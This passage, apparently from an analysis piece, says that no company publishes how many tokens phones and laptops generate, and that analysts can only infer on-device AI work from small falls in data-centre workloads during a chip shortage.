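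The most useful number would be how many tokens phones and laptops generate. Apple, Google and Microsoft could estimate it from devices whose owners agree to share usage data, but none publishes a regular figure. Until one does, analysts can only infer how much work is done on devices from falls in data-centre workloads, and those falls will be very small during a chip shortage.
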